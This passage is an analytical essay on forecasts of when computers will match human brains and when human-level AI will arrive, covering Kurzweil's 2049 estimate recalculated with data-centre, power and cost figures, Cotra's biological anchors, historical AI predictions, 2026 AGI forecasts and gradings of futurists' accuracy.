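In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the computing power of all human brains together at 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. His formula passes that figure in 2049, as he said, though he rounded the date to 2050 elsewhere in the essay. He expected one cent to buy that much computing power by 2059.

His figures for world population and the computing power of one brain both now look high. There are about 8.2 billion people, and Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, so the target becomes 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s, about 24 times smaller than the original. The formula reaches that target in 2046, by which time it has speed doubling every eight months.

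Physics is a more serious problem for the $1,000 machine. Even at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information, a computer doing 2 × 10^26 ordinary FLOP/s would need 570 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 18 hours of electricity would cost more than the computer. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle escape this limit, but nobody has built a practical computer that way.

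In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave 2045 as the date of the singularity, his term for technological change so fast that it breaks with earlier human history. AI Impacts reconstructed his argument from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computing in 2005, and will spend $1 trillion a year by 2030.
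3. The computers made in one year of the early 2030s will therefore add 10^26 to 10^29 calculations per second. All living human brains together manage about 10^26.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26, so a year's production will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.
5. The change in the early 2030s will be too small to count as a singularity, but the one in the mid-2040s will be profound enough.

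The "billion" in the fourth step comes from dividing a trillion dollars by $1,000, not from anything about brains or society. Once $1,000 of computing matches all human brains together, a trillion dollars of computing matches them a billion times over. The 2045 date is the 2049 forecast moved about four years earlier.

The book offers little support for that move. Its appendix still gives 2049, and his formula predicts that $1,000 will buy only 2.4 × 10^24 calculations per second in 2045, about 40 times less than the required 10^26. The first step also makes the later ones harder to reach, because going from 10^17 in about 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months. Starting from the top of the range in the third step would still require a doubling every eight months.

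AI Impacts mainly objects to Kurzweil's threshold. It sees no reason why a billion times human computing power should be the point at which society changes, or why matching humanity's computing power every year in the 2030s would not be disruptive enough. It thinks the billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something dramatic should already have happened. This seems right to me, so the 2045 date depends on Kurzweil's judgement about social change as well as his hardware forecast.

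AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares a year's production of computers with the total stock of brains, when he should have used the total stock of computers or the work they do. But it calls this a minor gap, because annual production and total stock are similar if hardware lasts only a few years. They are even closer when the stock is growing fast. If the stock more than triples every year, as the stock of AI chips has recently, about 70% of chips in use are less than a year old. Using stock instead of production would then move the date by only a few months.

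The computers forecast to be produced in a single year in the mid-2040s, which together would perform 10^35 calculations per second, would need almost 300,000 gigawatts to run, even at Landauer's limit. That is about 15 times the rate at which people now use energy from all sources. Without reversible computing, this fourth step can't happen on Earth at anything like present energy use.

### The video that spread the 2049 date

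Many people learned of the 2049 date from a slideshow. Karl Fisch made it for an August 2006 staff meeting at Arapahoe High School in Colorado, according to the makers' *History of the Presentation*. The blog Postkiwi reported that he drew on several writers, including Kurzweil. Scott McLeod then removed many of the slides about the school, shortened the slideshow from eight minutes to about six, and released it in formats that were easy to share.

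The video, known as "Did You Know?" or "Shift Happens", spread widely in February 2007. Its makers counted at least 5 million online viewers by June and later at least 20 million for all versions. In The Fischbowl's *Over two million served* (2007), Fisch explained that any count would be incomplete because people had been passing the PowerPoint file around and showing it at meetings since August, and someone had started an email with a direct link to McLeod's version.

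A viewer in the gaming forum thread *Did you know?* quoted the video's line as "By 2049, a $1000 computer will exceed the computing capabilities of the human race". On an audio forum, Tarub quoted it as "the computational capabilities of the entire human species". Kurzweil originally wrote "around the year 2049" and gave the brain estimate, population and growth formula behind the date. The video included the year and the price but left out these assumptions.

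One viewer on the gaming forum asked since when calculating speed was the same as capabilities, and another doubted that growth would continue for so long without a plateau. On the audio forum, someone asked whether the $1,000 was in 2049 dollars. Kurzweil had adjusted for inflation, but that wasn't in the line they were quoting.

### The date worked out again

The date is easy to recalculate with modern figures. For 8.2 billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each:

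8.2 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s

In early 2025, the largest AI cluster was Colossus 1, with the power of about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the whole cluster did about 2 × 10^20. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. Putting these numbers into the date formula gives:

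2025 + ln(8.2 × 10^24 / (2 × 10^20)) / ln(2.5) = 2025 + 10.62 / 0.916 ≈ 2037

A computer would match all human brains together in 2032 if matching one brain takes only 10^13 FLOP/s, and in 2042 if it takes 10^17. Slower growth in computing power would change the date more. If growth is 1.67 times a year, which means doubling every 16 months, the central date moves from 2037 to 2046. The fastest supercomputer improved at close to that rate between 1997 and 2018.

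The largest site has grown a lot since early 2025. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits, since one H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100. An H100 matches Carlsmith's figure for one brain, so by that measure Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million people, or one five-thousandth of humanity.

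In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI forecast fairly accurately that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Forecasting a data center's computing power from satellite images and permits is much easier than extrapolating a trend over ten years.

Starting from Colossus 2, growth of 2.5 times a year gives a date of 2036. Recent growth has been faster. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace the date is 2034. Planned sites suggest growth closer to the slower rate. The largest one listed for January 2028 would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with 4 million at the slower rate and 5.4 million at the faster one.

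Colossus 2 is only loosely a single machine. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. SpaceXAI also shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, so its computing power isn't all used for one problem.

The date is earlier for all AI chips combined. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of over 15 million H100 equivalents. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate that capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, the total would reach about 45 million by the end of November 2026. If one H100 matches one brain, that is roughly the population of Argentina.

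Epoch AI's data on individual sites gives a similar number. The 99 data centres in its database have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, when it had only 86 sites. Dividing 15.7 gigawatts by 44% gives about 36 gigawatts worldwide. If every site did as much computing per watt as Colossus 2, the total would be about 42 million H100-equivalents.

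If the total computing power of AI chips keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it will match that of all human brains in about 2031. The range of growth rates gives 2030 to 2032. These figures leave out phones, home computers and ordinary servers, but including them would change little. Five billion phones at 10^12 FLOP/s each would add only about a tenth to the present total.

For $1,000 of hardware, the date is far later. At 16 bits, the RTX 5080 is still 36 doublings short of matching all human brains together. The gap would close in 2097 with a doubling every two years, or in about 2170 with one every four years, the recent pace for consumer cards. Large sites are no cheaper per unit of speed. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026, when it had 1.112 million H100-equivalents. That is 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000 at 16 bits, about a quarter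 of what the RTX 5080 gives, although the site's price includes the buildings, power supply and cooling.

| FLOP/s per brain | Largest site, growing 2.5 times a year | Largest site, doubling every 7 months | All AI chips, growing 3.3 times a year | $1,000 of hardware, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2031 | 2030 | 2027 | 2084 |
| 10^15 | 2036 | 2034 | 2031 | 2097 |
| 10^17 | 2041 | 2038 | 2035 | 2111 |

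In the middle row, the date depends far more on which hardware we count than on how fast its computing power grows. The dates for all AI chips and for $1,000 of hardware are 66 years apart. Kurzweil's 2049 forecast is for $1,000 of hardware, so a giant data centre that matched all human brains together in 2036 would not make it correct.

The table covers only part of the disagreement about the brain's computing power. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast collected by Anthony gives dates from 2035 to 2048 for the largest site, if it grows 2.5 times a year. All these dates assume that growth continues at the same rate, which is hard to believe given how much electricity the machines would use.

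### The power limit

AI sites have grown by using both better chips and more of them, and more chips need more power. Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. Colossus 1 needed about 300 megawatts in 2025. If that doubled every year until the calculated date of 2037, the largest machine would need about 930 gigawatts, nearly twice the average electricity use of the United States.

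Projecting from Colossus 2 still gives a very large power requirement. The site has 1,246 megawatts for its computers, and doubling that every year until 2036 would give about 850 gigawatts. Since mid-2024, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months, while computing capacity has doubled every seven. If both trends continued until 2034, the largest site would need about 520 gigawatts, slightly more electricity than the United States uses.

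Human brains need much less power than a computer that would match them. At 20 watts each, all 8.2 billion use about 160 gigawatts. On Carlsmith's estimate, one H100-equivalent matches about one brain. Colossus 2 has about 845 watts for each H100-equivalent, about 40 times what a brain uses.

The 2031 date for all AI chips looks even less realistic. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 8.2 billion H100-equivalents would need about 6,900 gigawatts, roughly twice the world's average electricity use. Better chips would reduce this to between 1,400 and 2,600 gigawatts by 2031, depending on which of the two efficiency trends continues, but nobody could build and connect enough power stations for that in five years.

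Plans for the next few years fall short of a yearly doubling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest under construction, with 2,263 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028. Doubling every year from Colossus 2 would require about 3,500 megawatts by then. Companies can build a large site in under two years, so they could still finish another in time. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size in a site's computing capacity would move the projected date by only about four months.

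Cost is also a limit. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, so matching 8.2 billion brains at that price would take about $260 trillion, more than twice the world's yearly output. If speed per dollar doubled every two years, one such machine would still cost about $10 trillion in 2036. Epoch AI put total US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026.

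### The exascale forecast

Supercomputer designers have already faced the power problem on a smaller scale. The fastest machine passed 10^12 FLOP/s in 1997 and 10^15 in 2008. At the same pace, it would have reached exascale, or 10^18 FLOP/s, in about 2019. Around 2010, the US Department of Energy and many designers were aiming to reach exascale in 2018.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass 10^18 operations per second on the official ranking in May 2022, about four years later than forecast. Two Chinese machines reportedly reached that speed in 2021, but their owners did not submit results. The forecast was right for lower-precision calculations. In 2018 Summit, an earlier Oak Ridge machine, exceeded that rate on a genetics problem using a mixture of shorter and longer numbers.

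Exascale computers were hard to build mainly because of the power they needed. The 2008 record holder used about 2.3 megawatts, so reaching exascale with a thousand copies of it would have taken about 2.3 gigawatts. Designers wanted to stay near 20 megawatts. Frontier met that target, using about 21 megawatts in the ranking test, but it came later than planned. From 2008 to 2022, the record machine's speed per watt improved about 120-fold, or 41% a year.

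The record for 64-bit computing speed doubled about every 18 months between 2008 and 2024. If it continues at that rate from El Capitan, it will reach 8.2 × 10^24 operations per second, enough to match all human brains, in about 2059. Requiring 64-bit precision is probably too strict for imitating a brain, whose signals are noisy, but the later date shows how much the AI dates depend on lower-precision arithmetic and rapidly growing budgets.

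### If power stops growing

If companies eventually stop adding power to the largest site, the date will depend on how quickly efficiency improves. Between 2019 and 2025, speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year while power doubled each year, so efficiency rose by 25% a year. The records since 2024 imply about 43% a year, close to the exascale designers' 41%.

Epoch AI calculated that the largest machine would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if the earlier trends continued. If power stopped growing at 10 gigawatts, efficiency would have to improve nearly 700-fold from Colossus 2's level for a machine to match all human brains together. That would take until 2045 if efficiency improved by 43% a year, and until 2056 if it improved by 25%. With a limit of 100 gigawatts, the dates would be 2039 and 2046.

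A date in the 2040s is therefore reasonable for a single very large site, if Carlsmith's estimate is about right and efficiency keeps improving for another two decades. This does not support Kurzweil's forecast, because a 10-gigawatt data centre costs far more than $1,000.

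## Dates for machines that match human ability

A computer as fast as a brain would still need the right software to match human ability. In 2008 the fastest supercomputer reached the speed Carlsmith estimates for one brain, but nobody at the time could have programmed it to hold a sensible conversation. Either a brain needs far more computation than that, or AI researchers lacked something other than hardware.

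Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call one common type of forecast "Moore's law hence AI". The forecaster assumes that AI will arrive as soon as computers match some property of the brain. Bostrom's 1998 paper is one of their examples.

Armstrong and Sotala base their objection on a distinction between grind and insight. Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Video game companies, for instance, often release games later than announced, but seldom absurdly late. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Moore's law describes grind, so a forecaster who uses it to predict when AI will arrive also has to show that AI needs no new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

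Researchers still disagree about whether human-level AI will take a fundamental breakthrough. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 52% thought a breakthrough was needed, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be.

### Running a program and training one

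Companies now create most of their AI programs by training them. Training starts with billions of arbitrary settings and runs the program through an enormous number of examples, changing the settings a little each time to improve its answers. Running the finished program once takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it.

Brain estimates like Carlsmith's give the speed needed to run a program, in FLOP/s. Engineers measure training by the total number of operations it takes, in FLOP. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. A machine working at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would need just over three years to do that much arithmetic, and Colossus 2 at its peak speed would need a little over a minute.

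On the same estimate, the brain of a 30-year-old has done about 10^24 FLOP since birth. OpenAI probably used more than that to train GPT-4, which still couldn't do many things that a 30-year-old can. Today's training methods seem less efficient per operation than human learning, so the human total probably underestimates the computation a machine needs.

### The biological-anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the estimate to forecast a date. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), she explained that her date was the year when someone could afford that much computation. She chose this as a proxy because it was concrete enough to calculate, and said that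 transformative AI might arrive before or after that year.

Her method is known as "biological anchors" because each estimate of the requirement starts from something in nature. Her main anchors start from the brain's computing power, which sets the size of the model. She then used scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance, to estimate how many examples a model of that size would need. Roughly:

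training computation = FLOP per second to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example depend on how long the model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. Feedback is immediate for a model that guesses the next word, but may take weeks for one that learns to plan a project. Going from one second to one day multiplies the requirement by 86,400. Cotra also included more unusual anchors, such as all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, and took a weighted average of all the anchors.

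The rest of the forecast works like Moravec's or Kurzweil's, except that the growing quantity is "effective" computation. This counts money spent on training and cheaper chips, and also algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from fewer operations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's inputs had effective computation growing 3.6 times a year, and the gap to close was about twelve powers of ten. At a constant rate, the date formula gives:

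2020 + ln(10^12) / ln(3.6) ≈ 2042

Cotra's own median was about 2050, since she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became very large.

In 2025, John Crox compared Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020 and found that effective computation had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, much faster than she had assumed. Putting that rate into the same formula moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which she had put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%.

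Cotra had based that input mainly on one paper, which measured how quickly researchers cut the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program. The requirement had halved every 16 months, or fallen about 1.7-fold each year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't work directly on a task that no model can do yet. Later research suggested adjusting the rate upward instead, because progress tends to be slower on an old, easy task than at the frontier. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

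Cotra revised her own forecast in 2022, moving her median to about 2040 and giving a 15% chance by 2030. One of her main reasons was that she had been imagining AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, and now thought AI that could automate most of AI research might be enough, because it could then build the rest. In 2023, Tom Davidson added this kind of feedback to her forecasting model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox reran Davidson's version with Epoch AI's growth figures, he got 2030.

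Critics at the time mostly attacked the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, didn't trust them and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, pointed out that an elaborate model can depend on one or two guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Nostalgebraist's point has held up best. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for its growth rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

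Astral Codex Ten describes as encouraging the corrected model's date of 2030, which is close to what many people in the field now expect. But those people have seen the same growth figures, so their agreement adds little evidence for the date. Crox corrected the growth rates, but nobody can check the training requirement until someone trains a transformative model.

### Dartmouth, Simon and Minsky

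Researchers predicted human-level machines long before anyone could estimate how much training such machines would need. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if a well-chosen group worked on them for one summer.

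The Dartmouth meeting gave artificial intelligence its name, but machines took decades to use language well. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the meeting's proposal "wildly inaccurate", though they think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. The proposal is worded vaguely enough to be judged less harshly. Newell and Simon brought a program that proved theorems in logic, which could count as a significant advance on one of the problems, although they had written it before the meeting.

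In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In 1985 no machine could drive a taxi or translate a novel. In 1967 Minsky wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 30 years at most, his deadline passed in 1997. A computer beat the world chess champion that year, but machines still could not do most other intellectual work.

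Both forecasts would probably have failed for lack of computing power alone. The Cray 2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, peaked at about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith's figure for one brain is about 500,000 times higher. Simon and Minsky were relying on programmers to find methods that needed far less computation than the brain seems to use.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Simon's twenty-year forecast fits an old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this with a database of 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, collected the predictions by searching the literature. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI.

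Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence or only for a partial AI, he used that date unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases like "during this century", so another reader might have chosen slightly different years.

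He and Sotala split the predictions into 62 by people with relevant expertise and 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs. Of the experts' predictions, 21 (34%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 (39%) of the others. With so few predictions, that difference could easily be chance. The experts also often disagreed with each other by 50 years or more.

The most common prediction in the database Armstrong and Sotala analyzed was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, but only a third of the experts chose that range. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that people may favor it because the technology is close enough to make their work matter, but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. They found less support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate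 the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 came within five years of it.

They also looked at 15 predictions that had already failed, and found much the same spread of horizons. This is a reason to be suspicious of the later predictions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, someone who said "twenty years" in 2012 will have been right, even though the horizon was the same as Simon's. A stronger argument against the predictions is that the people making them don't get quick feedback. Experts tend to judge well when they do similar tasks many times and soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI twenty years ahead gets no feedback for twenty years.

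In later surveys, the predicted date has drawn closer, contrary to the joke that it is always the same number of years away. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which they gave this an even chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the predicted wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24.

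### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Published dates for human-level AI, which many call artificial general intelligence (AGI), now range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters define it very differently.

The latest date from a recent expert panel is 2050, the experts' median in a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026. The institute regularly questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a good forecasting record. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which the Korean blogger Lee (2026) describes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought about 80% likely, so without that assumption an even chance would come somewhat later.

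The AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is at the other end of the range. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, also ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee objects that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so it isn't clear how he will grade this prediction next year. Benaich graded two of his ten predictions from the previous year as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

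Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

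| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
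| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on hard questions and programming problems | 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 (weaker version) | One system passes an easier Turing test, language and maths tests, and learns an old video game | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
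| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027 |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |

The two AI Impacts median dates come from the same survey of 2,778 researchers but are 69 years apart. The definitions should give similar dates, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Quoting only one date gives a misleading idea of what these researchers think.

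In the Cybernews survey, 22% of researchers said AGI has already arrived, under a definition that requires it to do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. Including those who expect it within five years, the share is 66%. The survey was small and conducted online, so it may not represent AI researchers in general.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its date

The AI Futures Project's milestones are about replacing workers at AI companies. One of them, the "Automated Coder", is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

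Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then set out a simple way to calculate the date. They start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder at 20:

5 months × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

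Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The date is sensitive to the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029. The doubling time is based largely on surveys in which employees of the AI company Anthropic estimated their own speedup, and the forecasters suspect that employees overestimate it.

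Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, because of a new METR report. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI's own contribution explained about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

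Outsiders can't fully check the evidence for this change. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from the public version because it thought competitors could use it. METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomed the move towards earlier dates but still put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

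The strongest case against the 2027 date comes from data on ordinary work. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares the trend in this measure with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies. Naam thinks the tests exaggerate because their designers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

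Naam had little data from Anthropic, and METR's report covered only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied. But the 2027 date depends on AI replacing researchers in their actual jobs, so Naam's measure is more relevant where it is available.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's test scores. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, assessed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some he made on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He had expected more progress on maths and programming than most of the panel did, but the results were still well above his forecasts.

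| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

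The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI claimed a proof of one of those in September 2026. Mathematicians may take years to confirm it, but AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

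He attributes his early errors partly to an ambiguous trend. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores by overlooking the importance of small gains. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and a few more doublings take a system most of the way to 100%.

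Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, but by March she thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Even METR's staff hadn't expected what they found at Anthropic, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

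### Recent forecasts that were too fast

The scenario *AI 2027* described companies fully automating coding and then reaching superintelligence in 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included. At 75% of the predicted pace, progress predicted to take 12 months would take 16.

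The scenario was too slow in some respects. In it, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. On METR's figures, AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Yet in August its authors thought the speedup from AI was well behind schedule. They were using a somewhat different measure then, but such a large change in three months suggests nobody can yet measure this speedup precisely.

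Predictions that AI would replace people by a certain year have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent forecasts, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The one correct forecast was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four wrong ones were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents the same year. The ledger is a small private project that picks the most publicized claims, so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

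Todd is less critical of company leaders, who he thinks were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Recent forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and, in the most prominent cases, to set too early a date for it to take over someone's job. A date for AGI that depends on AI replacing workers could still be too early even if test scores keep beating expectations.

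## Famous futurists graded: Kurzweil, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Some of the people who predicted faster computers and AI also made hundreds of other predictions, many of them for dates that have now passed. More people have graded Kurzweil's predictions than anyone else's in this group, and their results range from 7% to 86% correct. The graders chose different predictions, divided them up differently and disagreed about how loosely to read them.

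### Kurzweil's own grade

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions the book made for 2009. He rated 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, which puts 86% in the first two categories. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two, which he thought was close enough because the book made its forecasts by decade.

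Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and given himself 94%. The science journalist John Rennie reported that count in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* and complained that Kurzweil defended his predictions by stretching the meaning of ordinary words. Kurzweil had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He graded this essentially correct by counting phones, cameras, headsets, the printer on the desk, and each processor core in new chips as a separate computer. Rennie asked how many people carried a dozen computers, and how many of their devices were networked, apart from a phone and its earpiece.

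Other futurists have graded themselves just as generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist who made forecasts in the 1990s about 2025 called 66% of them correct and another 22% essentially correct, for a total slightly above Kurzweil's. Luu mentions another who gave himself five out of ten, while most readers on a technology forum gave him zero or one.

### The volunteer assessments

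Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI predictions with Sotala, wanted independent graders for Kurzweil's forecasts. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. According to a companion piece, he recruited the volunteers on Reddit and on Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order, so that those who gave up early would not all skip the same ones.

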